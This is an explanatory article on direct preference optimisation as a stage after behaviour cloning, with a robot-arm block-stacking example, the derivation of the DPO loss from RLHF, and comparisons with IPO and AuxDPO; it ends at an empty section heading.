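# Direct preference optimisation as a refinement stage after behaviour cloning

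## Behaviour cloning, preference pairs and the two-stage recipe

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to act by having it copy recordings of someone else acting. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts such a machine afterwards, using pairs of behaviours in which a judge has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method for language models, and roboticists have since adopted it. Developers usually run the two stages in that order, and during refinement they compare the system with an unchanged copy of the cloned one.

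Most of what follows uses the example of a robot arm that has to set a red block on top of a blue one. At some moment the arm holds the red block just above the blue one, but a centimetre too far to the right. A person steering the arm by remote control would nudge it left, lower it and open the gripper.

### Copying demonstrations

A policy is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives each possible action $a$ in a situation $s$ a probability, commonly written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions from the start of a task to its end. For the block, that means a few hundred camera images, each with the motor command that followed it. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from an expert.

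Behaviour cloning breaks the demonstrations up into separate examples of "in this situation, the expert did that", and trains the policy to give the expert's action a high probability. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and $D$ for the set of demonstrations. Suppose the arm has only three options when the block hangs off-centre: nudge left, lower at once, or lift away. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expert nudged left, so this example adds $-\log 0.6$, about 0.51, to the loss. If training raises the 0.6 to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.11. Real motor commands are continuous numbers, and the robot-learning survey *Physical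 AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that many robot policies therefore minimise a squared error or some other substitute for the log-probability.

For language models, training with this same loss is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the trajectory is the whole response. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out this correspondence term by term, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SFT as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations. Results about robots trained by behaviour cloning may therefore be relevant to fine-tuned language models, and vice versa, though the difference between tokens and motor commands matters a good deal.

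### How small errors grow

Supervised learning assumes that a system will face examples from the same source as its training data, but a policy's own actions affect which situations it meets next. If the cloned arm comes down slightly too fast, it may tilt the blue block. The expert never tilted one, so no demonstration covers this situation, and the policy's next action is a guess. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts is called covariate shift. It leads to compounding error, in which a mistake creates an unfamiliar situation where further mistakes are more likely.

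Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. If the clone chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, the task lasts $T$ steps, and each step has a cost of at most 1, then the clone's expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. This is because the first slip may happen at any of the $T$ steps, with a chance of about $\varepsilon$ at each, and the policy may then keep making mistakes for the rest of the task, which is at most $T$ steps.

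Over 200 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected loss would be 0.2 if mistakes never led the policy into new states. The bound allows an expected loss of 40, and doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

That is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the cost does grow with the square of the length. It also offers a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which the cloned policy acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches, and the policy trains again on the old and new examples together. The extra cost then grows roughly linearly with $T$, provided the expert could recover from a single wrong action within a few steps. DAgger requires an expert who is available during training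 to label these new situations.

In later theory, how badly errors compound depends heavily on whether actions are discrete or continuous. With discrete actions, such as tokens or chess moves, compounding error can be much milder than the square law suggests. Foster and co-authors showed in 2024 that cloning with the log-probability loss can in some settings remove the penalty for task length. Their result requires the learner to match the expert's action probabilities very closely, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains why a robot cannot meet that requirement. If the expert's command is exactly 3.7 degrees and the clone outputs 3.7001, a measure that counts exact matches scores the output as a complete failure.

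For such continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is worse than the square law. Their result applies to clones whose commands vary smoothly with the situation, with at most some fixed random noise added. It holds even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself, and for any algorithm that learns from expert data alone. They also find ways to avoid this growth, including action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time and carries them out without taking new observations, and collecting demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

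It is less clear how much of real robots' trouble comes from compounding error. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies for simulated arms on an unending stream of new demonstrations. Policies that chose a new action at every step still failed almost completely on a single-block task, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time coped, so a shortage of data cannot be the explanation. But in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a competing explanation in the demonstrators' memory. People pause, keep count and remember what they have just tried, and a policy that sees only the last frame or two lacks that information. In their simulated tests, this had a much stronger influence than compounding error on the best number of actions to execute before checking the scene again. A second training stage that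 dealt only with compounding error might therefore leave a good part of the problem unsolved.

### What a preference pair adds

A preference pair is two options for the same situation, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). For the off-centre block, the chosen behaviour is to nudge left and then lower. The rejected behaviour is to lower at once, which makes the red block land half over the edge and slide off.

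The demonstration contained only the first of these. Cloning raises the 0.6 in the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the total of the other two must fall. The loss does not depend on how that total is divided between them. A policy with 0.7, 0.29 and 0.01 has the same cloning loss in this situation as one with 0.7, 0.01 and 0.29, although lowering at once (the second action) drops the block and lifting away (the third) wastes a second. The pair adds the information that lowering at once, which the cloned policy does with probability 0.3, is wrong.

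Training a large network can go further wrong, because an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of similar responses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a language model of 350 million parameters on only the chosen responses from a dataset of dialogue preferences, and tracked the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Both rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Good and bad replies to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their wording, so a model that learns to produce good replies also gets better at producing bad ones. This is a single experiment on a model that was small even in 2024, but the mechanism follows from the loss, which does not directly penalise unwanted responses.

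Preference pairs also require people only to compare two responses, which Rafailov and colleagues observe is often easier than writing an expert one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, argues that imitation can teach any behaviour people can demonstrate, but not behaviour they can only judge. For example, someone who could never steer the arm well can still see which of two towers is about to fall.

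On a physical robot, though, true preference pairs are hard to collect. Once the block has slid off the tower, nobody can restore the exact situation and try the better action. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore does without pairs. A person takes over when the robot gets into difficulty, the system labels the ten steps before the takeover as undesirable, and the refinement stage learns from separate good and bad labels.

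### Two formulas

To train on preferences one needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each option has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that a judge prefers one option to another with a probability that depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ a' \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

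When the rewards are equal, the judge picks each option half the time. If nudging left has a reward 2 higher than lowering at once, the judge picks it about 88% of the time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics, derives the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. DPO makes use of the fact that preferences alone can never determine the absolute level of a reward, since adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged.

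One also needs a way to say how far a policy has moved from where it started. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose refinement changes the arm's action probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The new policy's divergence from the old one is then about 0.12. If the new probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 instead, it would be about 0.42. The measure is not symmetric, and it grows steeply when the new policy favours an action that the old one hardly ever took.

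### From three stages to a shorter recipe

Before DPO, the standard way to use preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages. Developers first clone demonstrations to get a reasonable policy. They then sample pairs of responses from that policy and ask people which response in each pair is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a separate network whose scores predict people's preferences under the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they train the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the cloned policy keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are meaningful, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

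This works, but it is laborious. It involves training several networks, and the policy has to generate fresh responses throughout the last stage. The shorter recipe keeps the cloning and replaces the rest:

1. Clone the demonstrations.
2. Freeze a copy of the cloned policy. This copy is the reference policy, and its numbers never change again.
3. Train the other copy on preference pairs, with a loss that falls as the chosen behaviour gains probability on the rejected one, both measured relative to the frozen copy.

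DPO uses no separate reward model and requires no sampling during training. The next section explains where the loss comes from and why it requires the frozen copy.

Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, applied the two-stage recipe to a small task. Their agent decides whether a health insurer should approve a procedure, fetching passages from the coverage rules one at a time and choosing when to stop. They cloned logged behaviour for 200 training passes, froze the result as the reference, and refined a second copy on pairs that set actions from more successful runs against actions from less successful ones. They warn that cloning must be fully trained first, because staying near a reference that is close to random doesn't help and the refinement suffers. The refined policy gathered enough evidence for the right decision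 in 92% of cases and fetched 10.6 passages on average. Cloning alone was as accurate, but it had to read exhaustively, up to the limit of 20 passages.

The gain is real, but it was measured on test requests from the same generator that produced the training requests. No test changed the rules, garbled a request or started the agent in the middle of someone else's mistake. The block-stacking arm could similarly improve at placing blocks on the same table under the same lamp, yet still fail when somebody knocks the table. Or the rejected examples might help it stay on course after a knock, because they show where the clone goes wrong. The result leaves open whether the second stage makes a cloned policy more robust or only better in the conditions it already knew.

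## How the DPO loss is derived from reinforcement learning from human feedback

The last stage of RLHF trains a cloned policy to score well on a reward model, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Earlier work had shown that this problem has an exact solution in theory, a formula that gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of its best policy. Substituting that expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss.

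### Reward, minus a charge for moving

Written out, the last stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the frozen copy of the clone, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from it. For a language model, $s$ is the prompt and $a$ is the whole response. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

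Suppose the robot arm has to pick up the red block. It can grip the block by a corner, by an edge, or squarely by two faces, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The demonstrators were in a hurry, so the clone uses these grips with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, leaving the policy unchanged gives an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty. Always gripping squarely gives a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of $\log 5$, about 1.61, which leaves 0.39. After the penalty, always using the best grip therefore scores worse than not learning at all, and the best policy lies somewhere between the two.

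RLHF normally finds the optimal policy by trial and error. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate through the sampling of a response and use reinforcement learning instead. The usual algorithm in 2023 was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The objective assumes that the situations $s$ come from a fixed distribution, whatever the policy does. This is true for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time. Each command to a robot arm changes the next camera image, so the assumption holds there only if we treat a whole trajectory as a single action.

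### The best policy

The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides the results by their total, $Z(s)$, so that they add up to 1.

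For the three grips with $\beta=1$, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by these factors gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving $\beta$ squares every factor and changes the probabilities to about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

| Grip | Reward | Reference | Best policy, $\beta=1$ | Best policy, $\beta=0.5$ |
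|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Edge | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Square | 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The proof is short. In any one situation, the objective is the average, over the policy's own actions, of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The definition of $\pi^*$ lets us replace $r$ with $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. The reference cancels, and the objective becomes

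$$\beta\log Z(s)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second lowers the objective unless $\pi=\pi^*$, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. For the grips with $\beta=1$, that maximum is $\log 2.79$, about 1.03, compared with 0.7 for keeping the reference policy. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on fitting language models to individual users, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and notes that the objective is strictly concave when $\beta$ is positive, so the optimum is unique.

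This step assumes that we can set the probability of every action in every situation independently. Zeng and colleagues describe it in their tutorial as optimising over the whole space of policies. A real network can't do that because it uses the same parameters for all situations. A change that improves one grip may spoil another, so a trained network will at best come close to $\pi^*$.

The formula also multiplies the reference's probabilities, so any behaviour with zero probability under the reference has zero probability under the best policy, however large the reward. If the clone never grips squarely, for example, the best policy never will either.

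### Reading the reward off the policy

Now turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for actions that the policy makes more likely than the reference does, and negative for actions it makes less likely. In the grip example with $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards are about $-1.03$, $-0.03$ and $0.97$. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by $\log Z$, so the differences between them are unchanged.

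The difficulty is computing $Z(s)$, which is a sum over every possible action. The sum is easy with three grips, but the language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{51}$ possible ten-token responses, which is too many to sum over.

$Z(s)$ depends on the situation and not on the action, so it can't be inferred from preferences, as the previous section noted. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding such an amount to the reward doesn't change the best policy either. Rewards that differ only by such an amount form a family, and each family contains exactly one reward that equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. Considering only rewards of this form therefore loses no generality. The proof requires that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference gives every response a nonzero probability. A language model with the usual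 softmax output meets the second condition in theory, but some of its probabilities may be too small to be useful in training.

### Into the preference model

Call the chosen action $a_w$ and the rejected one $a_l$ (for winner and loser). When we put the expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry model, $\beta\log Z(s)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in their difference:

$$P(a_w\succ a_l\mid s)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}\right)$$

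The sum that nobody could compute is gone. But the cancellation only works if both actions belong to the same situation. If the good grip comes from a recording in which the block lay flat and the bad one from a recording in which it stood on edge, there are two different values of $Z$, and they stay in the formula. Matching situations are easy to arrange for language models, where one can sample two responses to the same prompt, but not for physical robots, as the fallen block showed. The step also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model in the first place. (Rafailov and colleagues give a version for rankings of more than two responses, too.)

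We still don't know $\pi^*$. The last step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, and to adjust $\theta$ until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_w,a_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

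The DPO loss has the same form as the loss for fitting a reward model in ordinary RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Minimising it yields the best policy for that reward, provided the network is flexible enough and the preference pairs are informative enough. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the match with RLHF also depends on the quality of the reference model, which the next section discusses.

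The DPO loss has no KL penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference policy in the two ratios. Other methods from around the same time did not use a reference policy. One of them, sequence likelihood calibration, trains the chosen response's log-probability to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin, and adds a cloning loss. That is also a reasonable loss, but it isn't derived from the RLHF objective.

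### One pair, with numbers

Suppose the reference gives the chosen action a probability of 0.2 and the rejected action 0.4. Training starts from an exact copy of the reference, so the two probability ratios are 0.2/0.2 and 0.4/0.4. Both equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, about 0.693. Every DPO run starts at this loss because the initial ratios are 1 for any data.

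After some training, the policy gives each action a probability of 0.3. The chosen action's ratio is now 1.5 and the rejected action's is 0.75. Their logarithms are 0.405 and $-0.288$, a difference of 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0.069 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.069)$, about 0.659.

The policy now assigns the two actions equal probability, but the loss has fallen because it depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, not on which action is more probable. The fall is small because a $\beta$ of 0.1 turns a large change in probability into a small change in implicit reward. Fitting a judge who prefers the chosen action 88% of the time requires an implicit reward margin of 2, so the probability ratio of chosen to rejected has to grow from its value under the reference by a factor of $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million.

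In long text, this change is spread over many tokens. If each response has 200 tokens, the chosen response's tokens need to become only about 5% more likely on average, and the rejected response's tokens about 5% less likely. In a single decision between three grips, the same change pushes the rejected grip's probability almost to zero, because the chosen grip's probability can't rise above 1. A value of $\beta$ that keeps a chatbot close to its reference may therefore hardly restrain a policy that learns from single actions.

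### What an update does

Training changes $\theta$ step by step in the direction that lowers the loss, the opposite of the gradient. Write $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward of the policy in training. Then

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(s,a_l)-\hat r_\theta(s,a_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

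The bracket on the right pushes the chosen action's probability up and the rejected action's down. The reference's parameters are frozen, so its gradient is zero and it appears only in the weight, through the implicit rewards.

The weight is one minus the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the recorded preference. At the start it is 0.5 for every pair. If the implicit reward is higher by 2 for the rejected response, the weight is 0.88, and if it is higher by 2 for the preferred response, the weight is 0.12. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. In the numerical example above, the weight has only dropped to 0.48, so that pair still counts almost as much as it did at the start.

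Training can go badly without this weighting. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model with an unweighted "unlikelihood" loss, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. Because a log-probability can fall without limit, making the rejected response less likely always reduces this loss further. When asked to summarise forum posts, the model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

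The loss takes about four lines of code. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that because the reference model never changes, one can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which cuts peak memory use by about half.

### The 2023 experiments

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF optimise towards the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO reaches it in practice with three sets of experiments, on models that were small even then (up to 6 billion parameters).

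The first experiment came closest to testing the mathematics, because the true reward was known. The task was to continue the opening words of a film review with positive sentiment, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to rank them, which gave six pairs per opening. They then trained with DPO, PPO and other methods, in 22 runs that varied how closely the policy had to stay to the reference. Every 100 steps they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so this result reflects how hard PPO is to run well, and a better-tuned PPO might have closed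 the gap.

The summarisation experiment used Reddit forum posts, human preferences between summaries, and a GPT-J model already trained on human-written summaries. When the models always chose their most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. More random sampling made PPO much worse but affected DPO less. In a separate comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The raters agreed with one another 65% of the time in this comparison, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as often, so these judgements are noisy.

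The researchers also trained the cloned summariser further by behaviour cloning on the chosen summaries alone, which brought no significant improvement. This baseline matters more here than PPO because it shows that DPO's gain came from contrasting good summaries with worse ones, not merely from seeing more good examples.

The third task was dialogue, with 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies. No cloned model existed for these data, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies, and used it as the reference. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 preferred to the chosen replies in the test set. It did about as well as sampling 128 replies and letting a reward model pick the best, which is too slow for everyday use. The comparison with RLHF is weak here because the only PPO model the researchers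 tried was one that others had published, and they could not get it to beat the untuned base model.

DPO took a few more months to become widely used. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recalls that people had to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates, before Zephyr-β made DPO popular in October 2023. Open models such as Olmo 3 still used it in late 2025. Lambert says in the lecture that DPO leads to a solid model but not to the best one.

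### Inputs the policy was not trained on

Rafailov and colleagues ran one test outside the training data, in which they gave news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to summarisers trained on Reddit posts. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. With slightly more random sampling, the figures were 31% and 23%.

DPO kept its lead, but both figures are far below the 61% and 57% on Reddit. Some of that drop may be unrelated to the models, because the human-written summaries of news articles are different texts and perhaps harder to beat. More importantly for robustness, the test compares two ways of refining a clone but includes no figure for the clone before refinement, so it doesn't show whether either method made the clone better at handling unfamiliar input.

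The paper called this initial evidence and left open how a DPO policy generally behaves outside its training distribution, compared with one that learns from an explicit reward model. It also left open whether DPO suffers from over-optimisation, where a policy's learned reward keeps rising while its real quality declines. The dialogue model got slightly worse late in training, which might have been an example of this.

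Later work took up the first question by testing how well the implicit reward judges other texts. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preferences and checked how often each ranked new pairs correctly. The explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments on pairs from the same source as the training data, and in more than 90% on pairs from other sources. The differences were modest, though, since the implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most. The explicit model also did better on the shift from Reddit to news articles, where the DPO policy had beaten PPO. Those two findings are compatible because a better reward model helps little if PPO uses it poorly.

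Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a likely cause. An explicit reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of it, which largely reflects meaning. The implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of a synonym, because the two compete for the same place in the sentence. In a small controlled test, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agree with a statement over ones that disagree, and both learned the training replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit models were right every time. The implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance, so training had reversed their preference between agreeing and disagreeing replies when the wording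 changed.

With ordinary preference data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the effect was much milder, but it went in the same direction for paraphrased and translated responses. When the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit reward did at least as well as the explicit one. Ranking finished texts is a different task from generating them, so a policy can misjudge a paraphrase that it would never have written itself.

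## When DPO and RLHF give the same policy and when they do not

On paper, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy. Yet explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same preferences can judge a paraphrase quite differently. The derivation contains no mistake, but it rests on conditions that real training often fails to meet. We can write the claim of Rafailov and colleagues as an argument with four premises:

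1. People choose between two behaviours as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with finite rewards.
2. The policy network can represent the best policy for those rewards.
3. The preference pairs cover the behaviour that the trained policy might adopt.
4. Both training procedures reach the optimum of their objectives.

If all four hold, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy. Any of them can fail, and some failures favour DPO while others favour RLHF.

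### Preferences that look certain

DPO and RLHF can give the same policy even when people's preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. For example, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that the two methods still give the same policy in such cases, provided that some finite set of rewards fits the preferences best. Both methods then optimise the same imperfect rewards.

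A problem arises when no finite rewards fit the preferences best. If judges always prefer a square grip to a corner grip, the Bradley-Terry formula requires an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy never uses the corner grip. The KL penalty has no effect on the choice between these two grips for any $\beta$, because infinity divided by $\beta$ is still infinity.

Small datasets produce this situation even when people's real preferences are mild. Suppose 80% of judges prefer the square grip. With $\beta=1$, the ratio of square to corner grips should grow to four times its value under the reference. But if only three judges see the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three pick the square grip, making the preference look certain. The DPO loss on that pair then keeps falling however far the ratio grows beyond four times its reference value.

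In practice, RLHF overfits the same data less than DPO does. Developers usually regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can still outweigh them. Azar and colleagues point out that DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). RLHF and DPO in effect convert the probability of winning a comparison into a reward on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 99% to 99.6% counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. IPO maximises the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, minus the usual KL penalty. For recorded pairs, this leads to the loss

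$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_w,a_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The first two terms form the same margin as in DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as this margin grows, whereas the IPO loss is smallest when the margin equals $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond that. If the reference gives two actions equal probability and one of them always wins, DPO pushes the winner's probability towards 1 whatever $\beta$ is. IPO's best policy gives the winner a probability of 0.62 when $\beta=1$ and 0.99 when $\beta=0.1$, so $\beta$ again controls the distance from the reference.

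The original tests of IPO were very small. In one, each pair of three actions was compared once, and one action won both of its comparisons. DPO put all its probability on that action at every setting of $\beta$, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. The IPO paper left tests on language models to later work.

### A policy that cannot express the optimum

A real network can't set every action's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO fails for this reason alone. The example can be restated using the three grips from the previous section, with rewards of 0 (corner), 1 (edge) and 2 (square). The reference policy uses each grip a third of the time, so its average reward is 1. The policy being trained has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and its probabilities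 for corner, edge and square are proportional to $1$, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{-\theta}$. Making the edge grip more likely therefore always makes the square grip less likely.

Now suppose that almost all the pairs compare an edge grip with a corner grip. Judges prefer the edge grip 73% of the time, and with $\beta=1$ DPO matches this rate by setting $\theta$ close to 1. The probabilities become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, which makes the best grip the rarest, and the average reward drops to 0.85. More data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If most pairs compared square grips with edge grips instead, DPO would move $\theta$ the other way and improve the policy. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move $\theta$ in the right direction in both cases.

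In general, DPO fits the implicit reward that best matches the preferences, among those the network can express, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. If the network can't express the true reward, the model is misspecified, and the result depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant of DPO, AuxDPO, that adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response during training. These numbers can account for preferences that the policy cannot express. A penalty restricts them to changes in reward that would leave RLHF's solution almost unchanged. The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. They trained the model either on other MMLU-Pro questions or on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences about general chat. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

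| Method | Trained on chat preferences | Trained on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

The methods differ most when the training data are unlike the test data. After training on chat preferences, DPO made a small gain overall, but its accuracy fell from 38% to 33% in history and from 27% to 24% in law. The experiment did not include RLHF, and the extra numbers in AuxDPO might help for reasons other than misspecification, for instance by absorbing noisy labels.

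A reward model can be misspecified too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and RLHF when the reward model, the policy model, both or neither are misspecified, assuming unlimited data.

| | Policy can express the optimum | Policy cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can express the true reward** | The two are equal | RLHF is at least as good |
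| **Reward model cannot** | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

They checked these predictions with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy, and DPO did better with the weak reward model. When both were weak, DPO again did better, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. These tests used an online version of DPO, which trains on fresh samples.

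On language tasks, the policy is usually harder to learn than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a DPO policy has to assign a value to every possible next token, and this value depends on how the reference policy would be likely to continue. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes DPO less data-efficient. They prove it for two-token responses where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the true reward. With $n$ pairs, a reward model's squared error can be as low as order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about three times as large, ignoring constants. In their tests with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the explicit reward model also learned more from small datasets than DPO's implicit reward did.

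### Behaviour missing from the pairs

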